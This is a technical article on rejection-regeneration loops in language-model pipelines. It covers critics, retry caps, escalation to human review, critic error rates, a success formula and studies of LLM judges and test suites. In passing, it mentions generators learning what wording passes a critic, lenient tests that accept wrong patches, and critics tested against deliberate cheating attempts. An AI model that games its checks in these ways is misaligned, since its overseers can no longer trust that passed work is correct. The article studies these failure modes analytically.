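# Rejection and regeneration loops in language model pipelines: critics, retry caps and escalation to human review

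## The parts of a rejection-regeneration loop

Language models sometimes write incorrect text or code, so developers often check a model's output before it is used. The check is one step in a pipeline, a series of steps in which each step takes the previous step's output as its input. In a rejection-regeneration loop, a draft that fails the check goes back to the model, which writes a new version, and the new version goes through the check again.

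The generator is the language model that writes the draft. The critic accepts or rejects it, and can be a test suite, a fixed rule, a language model or a combination of these. A rejection is the critic's decision not to pass a draft, usually with written feedback attached. In regeneration, the generator writes a new version after a rejection.

The arrangement goes by many names. Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* calls it "review and critique" or "generator and critic", while Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* calls it a "maker-checker loop". *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) uses "evaluator-optimiser loop". Software engineers use the term "repair loop", which *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) defines as a workflow that generates, validates and repairs an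 artifact until it is correct or the number of rounds reaches a preset limit.

### One item through the loop

In outline:

```
draft = generate(item)
regenerations = 0
repeat:
    verdict, feedback = check(item, draft)
    if verdict is "accept":
        deliver(draft); stop
    if regenerations == cap:
        escalate(item) or abstain(item); stop
    draft = regenerate(item, draft, feedback)
    regenerations = regenerations + 1
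```

A pipeline that summarises supply contracts for a purchasing department might allow two retries. Every summary must cover the parties, price, duration and termination terms. The generator's first draft leaves out termination. The critic, a second language model that receives the draft, the contract and the list of required points, rejects the draft and comments that it omits clause 14, which lets either side leave with 60 days' notice. The generator receives the draft and the comment and writes a second version, which includes the clause but gives the notice period as 90 days. The critic rejects this version too, citing the incorrect figure. The third version says 60 days, so the critic accepts it and the department receives the summary. If the third version had also failed, the pipeline would have used both retries and would have either passed the contract to a lawyer or closed the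 case without a summary.

Real runs can be much smaller. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rule engines, describes one in which a model left the final full stop off a machine-readable rule. The model received the rule back with the checker's message that a full stop was expected, and its second draft passed all the test cases.

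An attempt is one draft submitted to the critic, and the first draft is attempt one. The cap is the largest number of regenerations allowed after it, so a cap of two permits three attempts. Researchers do not all count this way. Kiecker and colleagues number the initial generation as step 0 and count repairs from there, whereas the rule-drafting program of Handschuh and colleagues limits the total number of attempts. A "limit of three" can therefore mean three drafts or four. The rule-drafting program also stops early if the same error message comes back twice in a row.

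After a rejection, the model can either revise the draft or write a fresh one. For a revision, it is given the rejected draft and the critic's feedback, as in the contract example. For a fresh draft, it is not shown the rejected one. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), on correcting datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, explains that refining an existing formula may work better than starting over if the formula is reliable, but an unreliable formula may mislead the model that has to judge and correct it. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes a system for writing computer-checkable proofs that starts fresh when an edit fails validation. It discards the edit and repeats the same request, up to a limit.

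Loops handle the cap in more ways than the pseudocode shows. Escalation hands the item to a person because the loop did not settle it or was not allowed to. In *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (2026), which describes a system that advises manufacturing engineers, the critic can accept, revise or escalate, and the system escalates when the budget runs out instead of forcing an acceptance. The person receives the candidate recommendation, the checks it failed and a note of the minimum further information the system needs. A loop that abstains delivers nothing for the item, and nobody takes it over. Other loops let the last draft through. In *SciDER*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a research system whose coding stage commits its code when the check passes or the budget runs out, whichever comes first.

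The word "escalate" can have nearly opposite meanings in the technical literature. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), it means sending a draft to a more expensive language model for review. In Google's agent toolkit, a component sets `escalate=True` to leave the loop early because the draft is already good enough (Saboo, 2025, *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK*).

Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) define the loop formally in *WINSYN*. Their pipeline generates a fictional company's e-mail, with questions and reference answers, to test question-answering systems. A stage produces an artifact A⁽⁰⁾. A language model writes a critique R⁽⁰⁾ of it against an explicit rubric, and a deterministic validator (ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input) returns a verdict v⁽⁰⁾ of ⊤ (pass) or ⊥ (fail). If the verdict is ⊥, a refinement step uses A⁽⁰⁾ and R⁽⁰⁾ to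 produce A⁽¹⁾, and the cycle repeats with the superscript raised by one. The loop ends when v⁽ⁱ⁾ = ⊤ or when i reaches a cap set separately for each stage.

In this scheme, one part of the critic writes the comments and another makes the decision. Sutradhar and colleagues also separate the critic from the generator, using different prompts and, where possible, separate model calls, to lower the risk that a model approves its own mistakes. For some of the reference answers, a language model gives the verdict and lists each claim the evidence does not support, with a reason and a suggested action. The generator then tries again with that list in its prompt. If no answer passes within the allowed number of attempts, the pipeline abstains by discarding the question and logging a warning.

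### The four outcomes of a check

Whether a draft is correct and whether the critic accepts it are separate facts, so a check has four possible outcomes. Suppose the contract pipeline has written 100 first drafts, of which a careful lawyer would call 70 correct. With invented figures, the critic might sort them like this:

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 63 | 7 (false rejections) | 70 |
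| Wrong drafts | 6 (false acceptances) | 24 | 30 |

Two rates describe the critic. The true-accept rate, t, is the probability that it accepts a correct draft, here 63 out of 70, or 0.9. The false-accept rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong draft, here 6 out of 30, or 0.2. Judging a critic takes both rates, since one that accepts everything has a t of 1 but also an f of 1.

Both kinds of error appear in transcripts. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes pipelines in which one model solves a mathematics problem, another reviews the solution, and a revision follows. Some reviews were false rejections, in which the reviewer claimed that a correct derivation contained an error and proposed a change that led away from the right answer. The weakest reviewer often restated the solver's reasoning in polished language and declared it correct,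 and it approved at least one wrong solution this way. The examples were chosen for clarity, so they don't show how common these errors are.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) instead uses a catch rate, the probability that the check flags a true error, and a false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags correct work. In the notation above, the catch rate is one minus f and the false-alarm rate is one minus t. Dastidar also uses the symbol f, but for the false-alarm rate.

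"Correct" here means correct by a standard outside the critic, such as a reference answer or the lawyer's reading. If the critic had that standard, there would be no errors to count. Handschuh and colleagues sort failures into six kinds, including wrong format, missing content and statements the source does not support. The last kind in their list, "plausible but wrong", cannot be detected from the reply alone.

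### Neighbouring techniques

Best-of-N selection also produces several drafts and delivers one. *EvoFlux* (2026) defines it as generating N independent candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. All N are generated before one is chosen, no candidate draws on feedback about another, and one is always selected, even if all are poor. A rejection-regeneration loop generates a second draft only if the first is rejected, and it can end without accepting any. The two methods are similar when the loop writes each new draft from scratch, because it then uses the critic's verdict but not its feedback.

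Feedback changes which models do well. *Seq@K* (2026) compares scores from five independent attempts with those from five sequential attempts, where each attempt has the earlier ones and their feedback in context. On an instruction-following test, one model ranked last with independent attempts but tied for first with sequential ones. The longer context can make sequential attempts more expensive.

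A filter has a critic but does not send rejected output back to the generator. The software vendor Layerup documents one example. When a content-safety service blocks a request, the agent aborts that step without rephrasing or retrying and flags the case for human review. Handschuh and colleagues describe a more elaborate filter for payments, where regeneration has no place because nobody wants to improve a suspicious transfer. Rules and a language model each produce a decision to release, hold or block a transfer, and the strictest decision applies. If the model does not respond, the system counts that as a decision to hold.

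People confuse regeneration with retries after a technical fault, which look similar in a log file. In a technical retry, a server fails or a reply is cut off, and the program sends the same request again without a critic having judged anything. A failed request doesn't count as an attempt if no draft reached the critic. *Spec2Game* (2026), a test of whether models can write complete games, allows retries for network failures and truncated output but not for code that is complete and wrong. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) separates technical retries, limited to two per operation, from an agent's decision to revise a prompt and generate a new video.

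Such faults can be numerous. *RINI* (2026) records 273 failed attempts in the course of producing 1,080 finished outputs, and 254 of the 273 were server errors. Counting those as rejections would make the generator look far worse than it was. The distinction between a fault and a rejection can also be unclear. The same study permitted a retry when an output's length fell outside 0.65 to 2.0 times the original word count. This checks the content of a draft, so by the definitions above a draft that fails has been rejected, even if the program records the failure as a format error.

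Developers can also train models on rejected drafts. Dastidar's company, which sells an AI business analyst, trained small specialist models partly on its customers' accept, correct and reject judgements, and some of these models now do the checking in its verification loops. Training changes the model for every later item, while the loop changes only the current draft.

### Stopping on a judgement or on a check

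Loops differ in what counts as a pass. Some stop when a deterministic check succeeds, such as when the code compiles, the tests run or the database accepts the query. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), which concerns safety-critical software, the loop runs until every formal verification phase succeeds or it reaches the maximum number of generations. Other loops stop when a critic judges the draft good enough, which is the only option for qualities such as clarity or tone.

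Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, base their terminology on this difference. They use "Generator-Critic" only for designs that exit on a subjective judgement of quality, and coin "Self-Heal Loop" for those that repeat until an external verifier passes. Saboo instead uses "generator and critic" for pass/fail checks of correctness and "iterative refinement" for polishing quality. But a pass/fail verdict is not enough to make a check deterministic. In Saboo's example, the critic is a language model told to output "PASS" if a database query is valid, and it can misjudge validity in a way that the database itself cannot.

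SciDER, by Lin and colleagues, uses both kinds of check. Automatic checks test the code for syntax, data types and coding style, and a critic model then assesses the resulting analysis and experiments for accuracy, completeness and neutrality. The automatic checks are dependable on the points they cover, but code can pass all of them and still compute the wrong quantity. A critic that uses deterministic checks can still make errors, but it makes the same mistake every time, which is easier to find and fix than a judgement that changes between calls.

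### Inner and outer loops

The loop described so far is an inner loop, which repairs one output at a time. If a third of all contract summaries omit the termination clause, sending each one back is slow, and someone should rewrite the prompt instead. An outer loop automates that rewriting and evaluates each revised prompt by its results over many items.

*StraTune* (2026) works this way on "skills", reusable instructions that a model applies to a class of tasks. The system runs a candidate skill and the current one on the same training samples and counts improvements and regressions, where a regression is a sample that only the current skill solves. It rejects a candidate with more regressions than improvements, and it confirms a gain on a few samples before testing the candidate on more. An inner loop doesn't need these counts because revising the summary of one contract doesn't affect the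 others, whereas changing the prompt to improve one summary can easily make another worse.

### From Self-Refine to the designs of 2026

The inner loop in its present form dates from 2023, when Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a single language model write an output, comment on it and rewrite it in *SELF-REFINE*. Earlier refinement methods had typically trained a separate model on domain-specific data. Self-Refine needed only three prompts, for drafting, feedback and refinement. The feedback prompt asked for specific, actionable comments, and the model was given all earlier versions and comments for each rewrite. The loop ended when the feedback contained a stop signal or when it reached its limit of at most four iterations. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to code optimisation, this improved results by about 20 percentage points on average. Later researchers doubted how far a model can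 correct its own reasoning without outside information.

Self-Refine could not really reject an output. When its iterations ran out, it returned the latest version regardless of quality, and it had no step for handing a case to a person. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as the simplest of the pipelines that generate, verify and refine.

Later designs mostly changed the critic's side of the loop. In SciDER, the critic's verdict, PASS or REVISE, must go through an approval layer before it takes effect. The approver is a human expert using a web interface or, in unattended runs, another model that compares the critic's claims with the files. By default, each agent gets two retries. *MECA* (2026), a system for constructing mathematical conjectures, uses two independent critics. One looks for errors and counterexamples, and the other assesses whether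 the conjecture is new and worth having. Their verdicts include "audit incomplete", so that an unfinished check is not mistaken for one that found no problems.

In May 2026, Huang and Zhou moved Generator-Critic from the "loop" column of their classification to the "chain" column because, they said, production systems usually settle after one or two critiques. New proposals now include escalation to human review from the start. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) outlines a loop that extracts each material claim from a memo, checks it against the source documents and has the generator revise what fails. The memo goes out once no refuted claim remains; otherwise it goes to a human reviewer. The proposal is a sketch that nobody has implemented, and it doesn't specify how much checking and revision a memo should get before human review becomes cheaper.

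## The critic's errors and the limit they set

When the critic accepts a wrong draft, the loop stops, so allowing more retries can't help. How often this happens depends on the kind of critic and the kind of mistake.

### What each kind of critic detects

The simplest critics check form. A schema check confirms that a reply is valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data) and has every required field, with the right type of value in each. It does this very reliably, but it accepts a wrong price in a well-formed price field. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of structured output from small language models, puts such errors in a separate category and notes that parser retries fix invalid JSON but not wrong answers in a valid schema. Forcing a model to write only text that fits the schema produced more valid output but also moved errors into this category.

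A schema check can miss many errors. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right from text, 67.2% from images and 23.7% from audio. A schema check on the audio task would accept nearly every draft, right or wrong, so its false-accept rate f would be close to 1.

Tests go further because they run the code and compare the results with expected ones, but they catch only the faults they exercise. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give the example of a function that should return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's version wrongly converted decimals to integers, and it passed because the tests contained only integers.

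Similar gaps appear in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which models fix reported problems in real software projects and automated tests check the fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 problems from one version, in which the most common fault was lenient tests. One problem required that users be able to register with an invitation token and no e-mail address, but both tests supplied an e-mail address. Tests also leave out much of what a project's maintainers care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers who reviewed patches would have rejected many that had passed the automated grader.

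Tests reject correct work too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never named, so valid solutions that used another name failed at once. The 59.4% is unrepresentative because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, but the faulty problems still make up about 16% of the full set of 500.

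Tests can also give inconsistent results on the same code. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found this problem in the test suites for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. They also ran the tests of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of those solutions failed.

Few sources report both error rates of a test suite. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* gives figures from Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark. According to Datacurve, the tests of SWE-Bench Pro accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. The exact figures deserve some caution because Datacurve was grading a competitor and used a language model to decide which patches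 were correct. There is little doubt, however, that SWE-Bench Pro has serious faults. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

A language model can judge qualities that no test covers, but its error rates depend on which model wrote the draft. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks, then judge their own solutions, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families. Results improved most when models judged another family's solutions and least when they judged their own. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or its family. Even across families, a judge was more likely to accept a wrong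 solution the more it resembled what the judge would have written.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work as they write, so a second check has few errors left to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. All of these are open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the best current systems.

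The benefit of judging also depends on the task, and it was largest on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is much easier to check than to fill in, whereas checking the answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as answering it.

### The success formula

The critic's two error rates and the generator's accuracy determine how often a loop succeeds. Suppose that each draft for an item is correct with probability p, that the critic accepts correct drafts at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and that the attempts are independent. On any one attempt, the chance that the draft is correct and the critic accepts it is

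a = tp

and the chance that the critic accepts the draft at all, right or wrong, is

s = tp + f(1 − p).

For the loop to deliver a correct draft on attempt k, the critic must reject the first k − 1 drafts and then accept a correct one. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these terms for attempts 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

P(N) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

N is the number of attempts, so a cap of two regenerations means N = 3. The factor in the large brackets is the chance that the critic accepts a draft within N attempts. The factor a/s is the critic's precision, the share of accepted drafts that are correct. As N grows, the bracketed factor approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches a/s but never exceeds it.

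Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a pipeline that generates all N drafts and then picks one at random from those the critic accepts. The proof gives each draft a random arrival time, so picking at random among the accepted drafts is the same as taking the first accepted one to arrive, which is what a loop does.

If p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, then a = 0.36, s = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48, and the precision is 0.36/0.48 = 75%. The table shows the possible outcomes for an item, in rounded percentages, with this critic and with one that accepts only one wrong draft in fifty.

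| Attempts allowed | f = 0.2: correct | wrong | nothing | f = 0.02: correct | wrong | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 12 | 52 | 36 | 1 | 63 |
| 3 | 64 | 21 | 14 | 73 | 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 72 | 24 | 4 | 87 | 3 | 10 |
| No limit | 75 | 25 | 0 | 97 | 3 | 0 |

With f = 0.2, going from three attempts to five raises correct output by about eight points, and all further attempts together add three. Wrong deliveries double between the first attempt and the fifth. Cutting f to 0.02 has no effect on correct deliveries from a single attempt, because f applies only to wrong drafts. With more attempts, it increases correct deliveries because the loop stops on fewer wrong drafts and has more chances to reach a correct one.

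When only one attempt is allowed, the critic reduces the share of correct deliveries from 40% without any check to 36%. Iyengar found the same effect with a language model judging patches for SWE-bench Verified. When a coding agent had a single try at each problem, filtering its patches through the judge lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches. Such a filter may still be worth having, since in the worked example it also cuts wrong deliveries from 60% to 12%.

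Some loops release the last draft when they reach the cap, even though the critic has rejected it. In the example, a rejected draft is correct with probability 0.04/0.52, or about 8%. Releasing it after three rejections would raise correct deliveries by one percentage point and wrong ones by thirteen.

The precision can also be written as

a/s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t)).

The critic affects the limit only through the ratio f/t. Halving t to 0.45 while f stays at 0.2 lowers the limit from 75% to 60%. If f is 0.02, the same change lowers it only from 97% to 94%, but the loop approaches it more slowly, reaching 61% after five attempts instead of 87%. So when false acceptances are rare, false rejections mainly increase the number of attempts needed. The limit also depends on the generator, and is 33% with the original critic and a generator that is right only one time in ten.

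Lu and colleagues call the difference between precision and p the "verifier gain", which is 35 points in the example. It is zero whenever t equals f, so a critic that accepts 90% of correct drafts and 90% of wrong ones adds nothing, however many attempts the generator gets. They tested this measure on 144 pairs of generator and critic, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a larger calculated gain generally improved more in practice. The calculated gain matched the actual improvement more closely at ten attempts than at three, as one would expect, because it describes the limit. A team can therefore estimate the limit from one round of drafts and verdicts if it has correct answers to compare them with.

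### Unit tests and weaker generators

Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 how this limit works when the critic is a set of unit tests. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, as the critic, and judged correctness by much larger test suites that other researchers had written for the same tasks. For each model, they generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the larger suite. This share, called the precision, is the best result the model could reach with unlimited retries.

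The share was lower for weaker models. For several models it was below the accuracy that GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, reached in a single attempt without a critic, so no number of retries could have closed the gap. The setting favoured retries in one respect, since people had written the tests and the analysis assumed that the tests never rejected a correct program.

Stroebl and colleagues also scored the results, giving 1 for a correct program, 0 for delivering nothing, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

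The worked example shows how a loop can be worse than making no attempts. Each attempt gains 0.36 on average from correct deliveries and loses 0.12 times the cost of a wrong one, so it breaks even at a cost of 3. At a cost of 4, the loop loses value from the first attempt. With f = 0.02, the break-even cost is 30. The expected value is the same for every attempt here, so the best number of attempts is either zero or unlimited. With real items, the best number can fall in between because items vary in difficulty and later attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

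Iyengar ran a similar comparison on the same programs and presents it as a replication, but the rate it reports has a different denominator. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. On the original HumanEval tests, f was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, which looks like the opposite of Stroebl and colleagues' result.

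A stronger generator's errors can pass the tests more often even when a larger share of its accepted programs is correct. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and a fraction f of incorrect ones. Suppose also that a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 0.05, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with f = 0.3. The strong model's errors get through six times as often, but it makes so few that 97% of its accepted programs are correct, against 69% for the weak model. Because f depends on both the generator and the critic, a team that replaces its generator has to measure f again.

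If a critic gives a score, adjusting the pass mark can stop a stronger generator's wrong answers from passing more often than a weaker one's. Tests that only pass or fail can't be adjusted this way. Iyengar compared two Llama models under 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. At a fixed pass mark, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often under only 9, about what chance would give.

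### Correct drafts that nobody picks out

A model given many attempts often produces at least one correct draft, but the difficulty is recognising it. Coverage is the chance that at least one of N drafts is correct, which is also the success rate that a loop with a perfect critic would achieve.

Brown and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to generate 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The share of problems with at least one correct solution (coverage) rose from 82.9% with 100 solutions to 98.44% with all 10,000. Over the same range, the methods they tried for choosing a final answer improved at best from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, using the same solutions, puts majority voting at about 43%.

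Majority voting picks the answer that appears most often. If a model gets a problem right once in a hundred tries and makes the same mistake thirty times, voting picks the mistake, and generating more solutions only makes that outcome more certain. Scoring the solutions with a reward model did no better. Correct answers often came from valid reasoning that a better critic could have recognized, at least on an easier set of word problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers to those problems and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them.

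### When more judges lower precision

Taking a majority vote among several unreliable judges works well if their mistakes are independent, but language models tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models.

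To see what a vote does, let T_k be the chance that a majority of k judge calls accepts a correct draft, and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one. These take the place of t and f in the success formula. Since the limit depends only on the ratio of the two, k calls give a lower limit than one call exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

In words, the vote lowers precision if it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

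In Iyengar's numerical example, 60% of wrong drafts are convincing, and each call accepts them with probability 0.75. Each call accepts the other 40% with probability 0.05, so a single call accepts a wrong draft 47% of the time. With very many calls, the majority accepts every convincing wrong draft and none of the others, so the rate rises to 60%. All calls accept the same 90% of correct drafts and reject the other 10%, so voting changes nothing for them. With p = 0.4, the limit falls from 56.1% with one call to about 54% with three and 50.0% with very many.

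The limit can rise even when false acceptances increase, provided true acceptances grow by a larger proportion. If each call instead accepts any correct draft with probability 0.6, a vote over many calls accepts all of them. True acceptances then grow by two thirds and false ones by 28%, so the limit rises from 46.0% to 52.6%.

Real judges gave both kinds of result. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03, so the condition barely holds. Nine calls lowered the limit on 61% of the problems, but the average limit hardly moved and overall success changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra calls were more wasteful than harmful. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success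 by 1.2 points with four drafts and 4.8 points with 64.

Because the right number of calls varies, Iyengar proposes measuring it with a method called SPLIT. It uses a pilot set of items with known answers to estimate the generator's accuracy, the judges' error rates and how much the judges' errors overlap, then divides a fixed budget between drafts and judge calls. On items outside the pilot, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Always using nine calls lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, where extra calls do help but use budget that could have gone to more drafts. All of these tests reused published drafts and verdicts, and the method depends on a pilot that resembles what the pipeline will process.

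Using judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how strongly their errors went together. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effectively independent votes for k judges:

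k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same φ, this number would never exceed about 2.6, however many judges the panel had. The panel scored 72.0%, about the same as its best member at 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

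People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, and the "correct" answer is the one most of 100 people chose. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But a different task, choosing the better of two replies, also gave about two effective votes.

### Critics that reject everything

Another attempt can make up for a false rejection only if the critic might accept the next correct draft, and some critics never will. False rejections can therefore do more harm than the success formula suggests when f is small.

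In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write critics as executable programs for 222 tasks, such as calling software tools, changing database records and fixing code. They ran each critic on hidden examples, 4,993 in all, including alternative correct solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the critics accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong ones, averaged over the tasks. Crashes and time-outs counted as neither acceptances nor rejections. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first overall, wrote critics that accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones.

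Those averages don't show how unevenly false rejections are spread across critics. In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues could break down by task, between 87.9% and 96.0% of false rejections came from critics that rejected every solution to their task, including the correct ones. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the critics rejected every solution.

In a loop, how the critic's errors are distributed across tasks matters more than their average rate. For example, a critic might reject every draft on a third of the tasks, and on the rest accept every correct draft and 8% of wrong ones. On average, it accepts correct drafts at a rate of t = 0.67 and wrong ones at f = 0.053. With p = 0.4, the loop delivers a correct draft on the first attempt 27% of the time, exactly what the formula gives for a critic with those rates on every task. Within ten attempts,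 the loop would deliver a correct draft 87% of the time if the errors were spread evenly, but it does so only 59% of the time here, because retries can't succeed on tasks where the critic rejects everything. With unlimited attempts, the figures would be 89% and 60%.

One of these critics checked an agent's work on a bank's credit-card request. GPT-6 Astra had written a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless look-up of the customer's dispute history, which the task allowed. All nine correct solutions used the look-up, so the critic rejected them all. During development, the model had tested the critic on a supposedly correct solution that also lacked the look-up, but the test failed for another reason when the model ran out of its allowance for running code. The model submitted the critic without having seen it accept a solution.

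In other cases the tests passed, but only because they used solutions that the faulty rule happened to allow, so more tests of the same sort would not have exposed the problem. Yin and colleagues recommend varying a correct solution in ways the task permits and confirming that the critic still accepts it, though they have not tested how well this works. More reasoning did not fix the problem. In the separate GPT-6 Astra runs, a higher effort setting raised the overall score by 0.5 points with one agent framework and lowered it by 1.3 points with another.

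When every attempt fails, the critic may be rejecting everything, or the task may be too hard for the generator. Running one known correct solution through the critic distinguishes the two cases.

### The assumption of independent attempts

The formula assumes that the attempts on an item are independent and that p, t and f stay the same from one attempt to the next. Fresh drafts come closest to meeting these assumptions, but they can still fail to if the generator keeps producing nearly the same draft. A test that wrongly rejects one correct approach will reject it again on the next attempt, so five near-copies may be little better than one try. Iyengar lists such duplicates among the things SPLIT does not model.

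Feedback is meant to break the assumption, because a revision that draws on the critic's comments no longer has probability p of being correct. In the worked example, two fresh drafts deliver a correct result 55% of the time. If useful comments raise the second draft's chance of being correct from 0.4 to 0.6, that figure rises to 64%, about the same as for three fresh drafts. If a mistaken comment lowers the chance to 0.2, the figure falls to 45%.

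The critic's rates can also change, for instance when the generator learns from the comments what wording will pass. One can still calculate the chance of success by giving each attempt its own a and s, which a team has to measure on the items that reach that attempt. Each round then has its own precision, so there is no single limit a/s. Brown and colleagues kept attempts isolated from one another, and Lu and colleagues left loops with feedback to future research, so their results apply directly only to loops that start afresh after each rejection.

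## What regeneration does with a rejection

A rejection improves an item only if the rejected draft was wrong, the generator acts on the feedback, and the new version is correct. If the critic rejects a good draft, the generator may replace it with a bad one.

Each regeneration has one of four outcomes. A repair corrects a wrong draft, and damage introduces an error into a correct one. A miscorrection replaces one wrong draft with another, as when the revised contract summary included the missing clause but misstated the notice period as 90 days. Ignored feedback leaves the answer unchanged, which wastes a call if the critic was right but preserves a correct answer if the critic was wrong.

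The effect on accuracy is easy to write down for a pipeline that allows one regeneration and delivers the result without a second check. With p, t and f as in the success formula, suppose the generator changes a share u of the wrong drafts that the critic rejects, and a share c of those changes come out correct. Suppose also that a share d of the falsely rejected drafts become wrong. Accuracy then changes by

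(1 − p)(1 − f)uc − p(1 − t)d.

The first term counts repairs and the second counts damage. Miscorrections appear in neither, because the item was wrong before and is wrong afterwards.

### One generator and three critics

Faizan Tanveer measured all of these quantities in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three critics then reviewed the same 100 solutions without seeing the reference answers: the generator itself, the mid-sized model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that could solve almost none of the problems. After a rejection, the generator received its own solution with the critique and wrote one revision, which became the final answer. All the answers were numbers, so a program could mark them.

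| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (52% without review) | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Wrong drafts rejected, of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Correct drafts rejected, of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Feedback ignored, draft wrong | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Feedback ignored, draft correct | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

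With gpt-oss-20b as the critic, accuracy rose by 12 points, with twelve answers corrected and no correct answer lost. If review made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 2,000 trials. Self-review caught far more of the errors (85% against 56%), but its six-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, as could the six-point gap between the two critics. Self-review clearly made more false rejections, rejecting 35% of the correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 2%.

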